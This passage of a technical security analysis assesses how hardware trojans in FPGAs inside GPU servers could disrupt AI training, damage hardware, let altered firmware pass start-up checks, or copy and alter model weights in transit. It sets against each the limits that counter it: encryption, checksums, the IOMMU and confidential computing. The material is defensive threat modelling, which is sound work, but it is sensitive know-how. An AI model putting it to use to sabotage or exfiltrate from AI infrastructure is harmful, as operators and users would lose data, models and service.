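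As with any signed bitstream, none of this would stop a trojan that Nvidia or one of its suppliers included in the official file.

### What a trojan could do in each position

| Position | Possible effect | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Power and fault control | Stop a server, damage parts, cause random errors | Protection built into the GPUs and power supplies |
| Start-up check | Let altered firmware run | Other roots of trust, separate measurement of the FPGA |
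| Network or storage card | Read, copy, alter or drop unencrypted data | Encryption, checksums, limits on memory access |

**Power and fault control.** The simplest attack is to cut the power or hold the processor in reset. When one server fails, a large training run usually has to stop and restart from the last saved copy of the model. A trojan that stopped many servers at once could cause a long outage, particularly if it stopped them again after every restart.

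A companion FPGA is well suited to a trojan that waits a long time before activating, because the chip can stay on when the rest of the server is off. At 25 million cycles a second, a 48-bit counter takes 130 days to fill, and restarting the operating system would not reset it. Nvidia's instructions require administrators to cut even the standby power after each firmware update, which would incidentally reset the counter.

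Damaging the hardware is harder but possible. In 2023, researchers at the University of Birmingham sent commands to a Supermicro server's voltage regulators through its baseboard management controller (BMC). Too high a voltage permanently damaged the processor, and too low a voltage caused errors in its calculations. An FPGA connected to the same regulators could send the same commands, provided the regulators accepted voltages outside the safe range. On a GPU, low voltage might corrupt some of a model's answers, but the attacker could not easily choose which ones.

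Ignoring a cooling failure would probably do less harm, because the GPU's own temperature sensors would detect the heat with ample time for the GPU to slow down or switch off. If coolant stopped flowing to a GPU drawing 1,000 watts, a one-kilogram copper cooling plate would warm by about 2.6 degrees a second, since it absorbs 385 joules per degree. It would take 19 seconds to rise by 50 degrees. Hiding a leak could be more destructive, because those sensors can't detect water on the circuit board.

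A trojan in an FPGA that checks firmware at start-up could accept an extra signing key, or ignore a failed check as the altered Cisco bitstream did. Nothing would look wrong until someone installed malicious firmware. That firmware could then take control of the operating system and copy a model or change any of its weights. The trojan would only let the firmware pass the check, so the attacker would still need a way to deliver it.

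The processor or GPU may also check its own firmware independently, in which case an attacker would have to defeat more than the FPGA. Newer Nvidia GPUs also have a confidential computing mode that encrypts data traveling between the GPU and a protected part of the processor. This mode is meant to keep a model private even from the server's operating system, but the operator has to turn it on.

**Network and storage cards.** If the server encrypts traffic before it reaches the card, a trojan can learn little more than the traffic's size, timing and destination. If the trojan alters an encrypted packet, the receiver normally detects the change and discards the packet. This protection is lost if the card does the encrypting, because the FPGA then receives unencrypted data. Users' connections to a chatbot are normally encrypted, but an operator may decrypt their requests at a gateway and forward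 them to the GPU server. A trojan in the server's card could then read the requests if the operator doesn't encrypt its internal traffic.

Model files are the most valuable data on this path. When a server loads an unencrypted model from remote storage, every weight passes through the card, so a trojan could copy the file to another address or replace chosen weights. Replacing weights resembles the swap that Warnecke and colleagues demonstrated, but it happens before the weights reach the server's memory, so a checksum computed on the server after loading would catch it.

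Network cards can also read and write a server's main memory directly, and some systems let them do the same with GPU memory. Processors have a unit called an IOMMU that restricts each device to the memory assigned to it. If the operator configures it well, a trojan in the card could reach the memory set aside for network data but not the model's weights. Otherwise, the trojan could be nearly as dangerous as malicious firmware.

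A companion FPGA that only controls power is poorly placed to attack a model, because users' requests and the model's weights don't pass through it. It receives temperatures, voltages and status signals, which might reveal when a GPU is busy but not what a user has asked. Its connections are also slow. Even if a GPU exposed its memory over a management bus running at one million bits a second, which it normally would not, reading the 141 gigabytes of an H200 would take 13 days.

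The FPGAs inside GPU servers are exposed to hardware trojans, but experiments on neural network accelerators are a poor guide to that exposure because a power sequencer doesn't classify images. Comparing an accelerator's answers with another machine's also wouldn't reveal a trojan in a start-up check, because the model's answers would stay correct.
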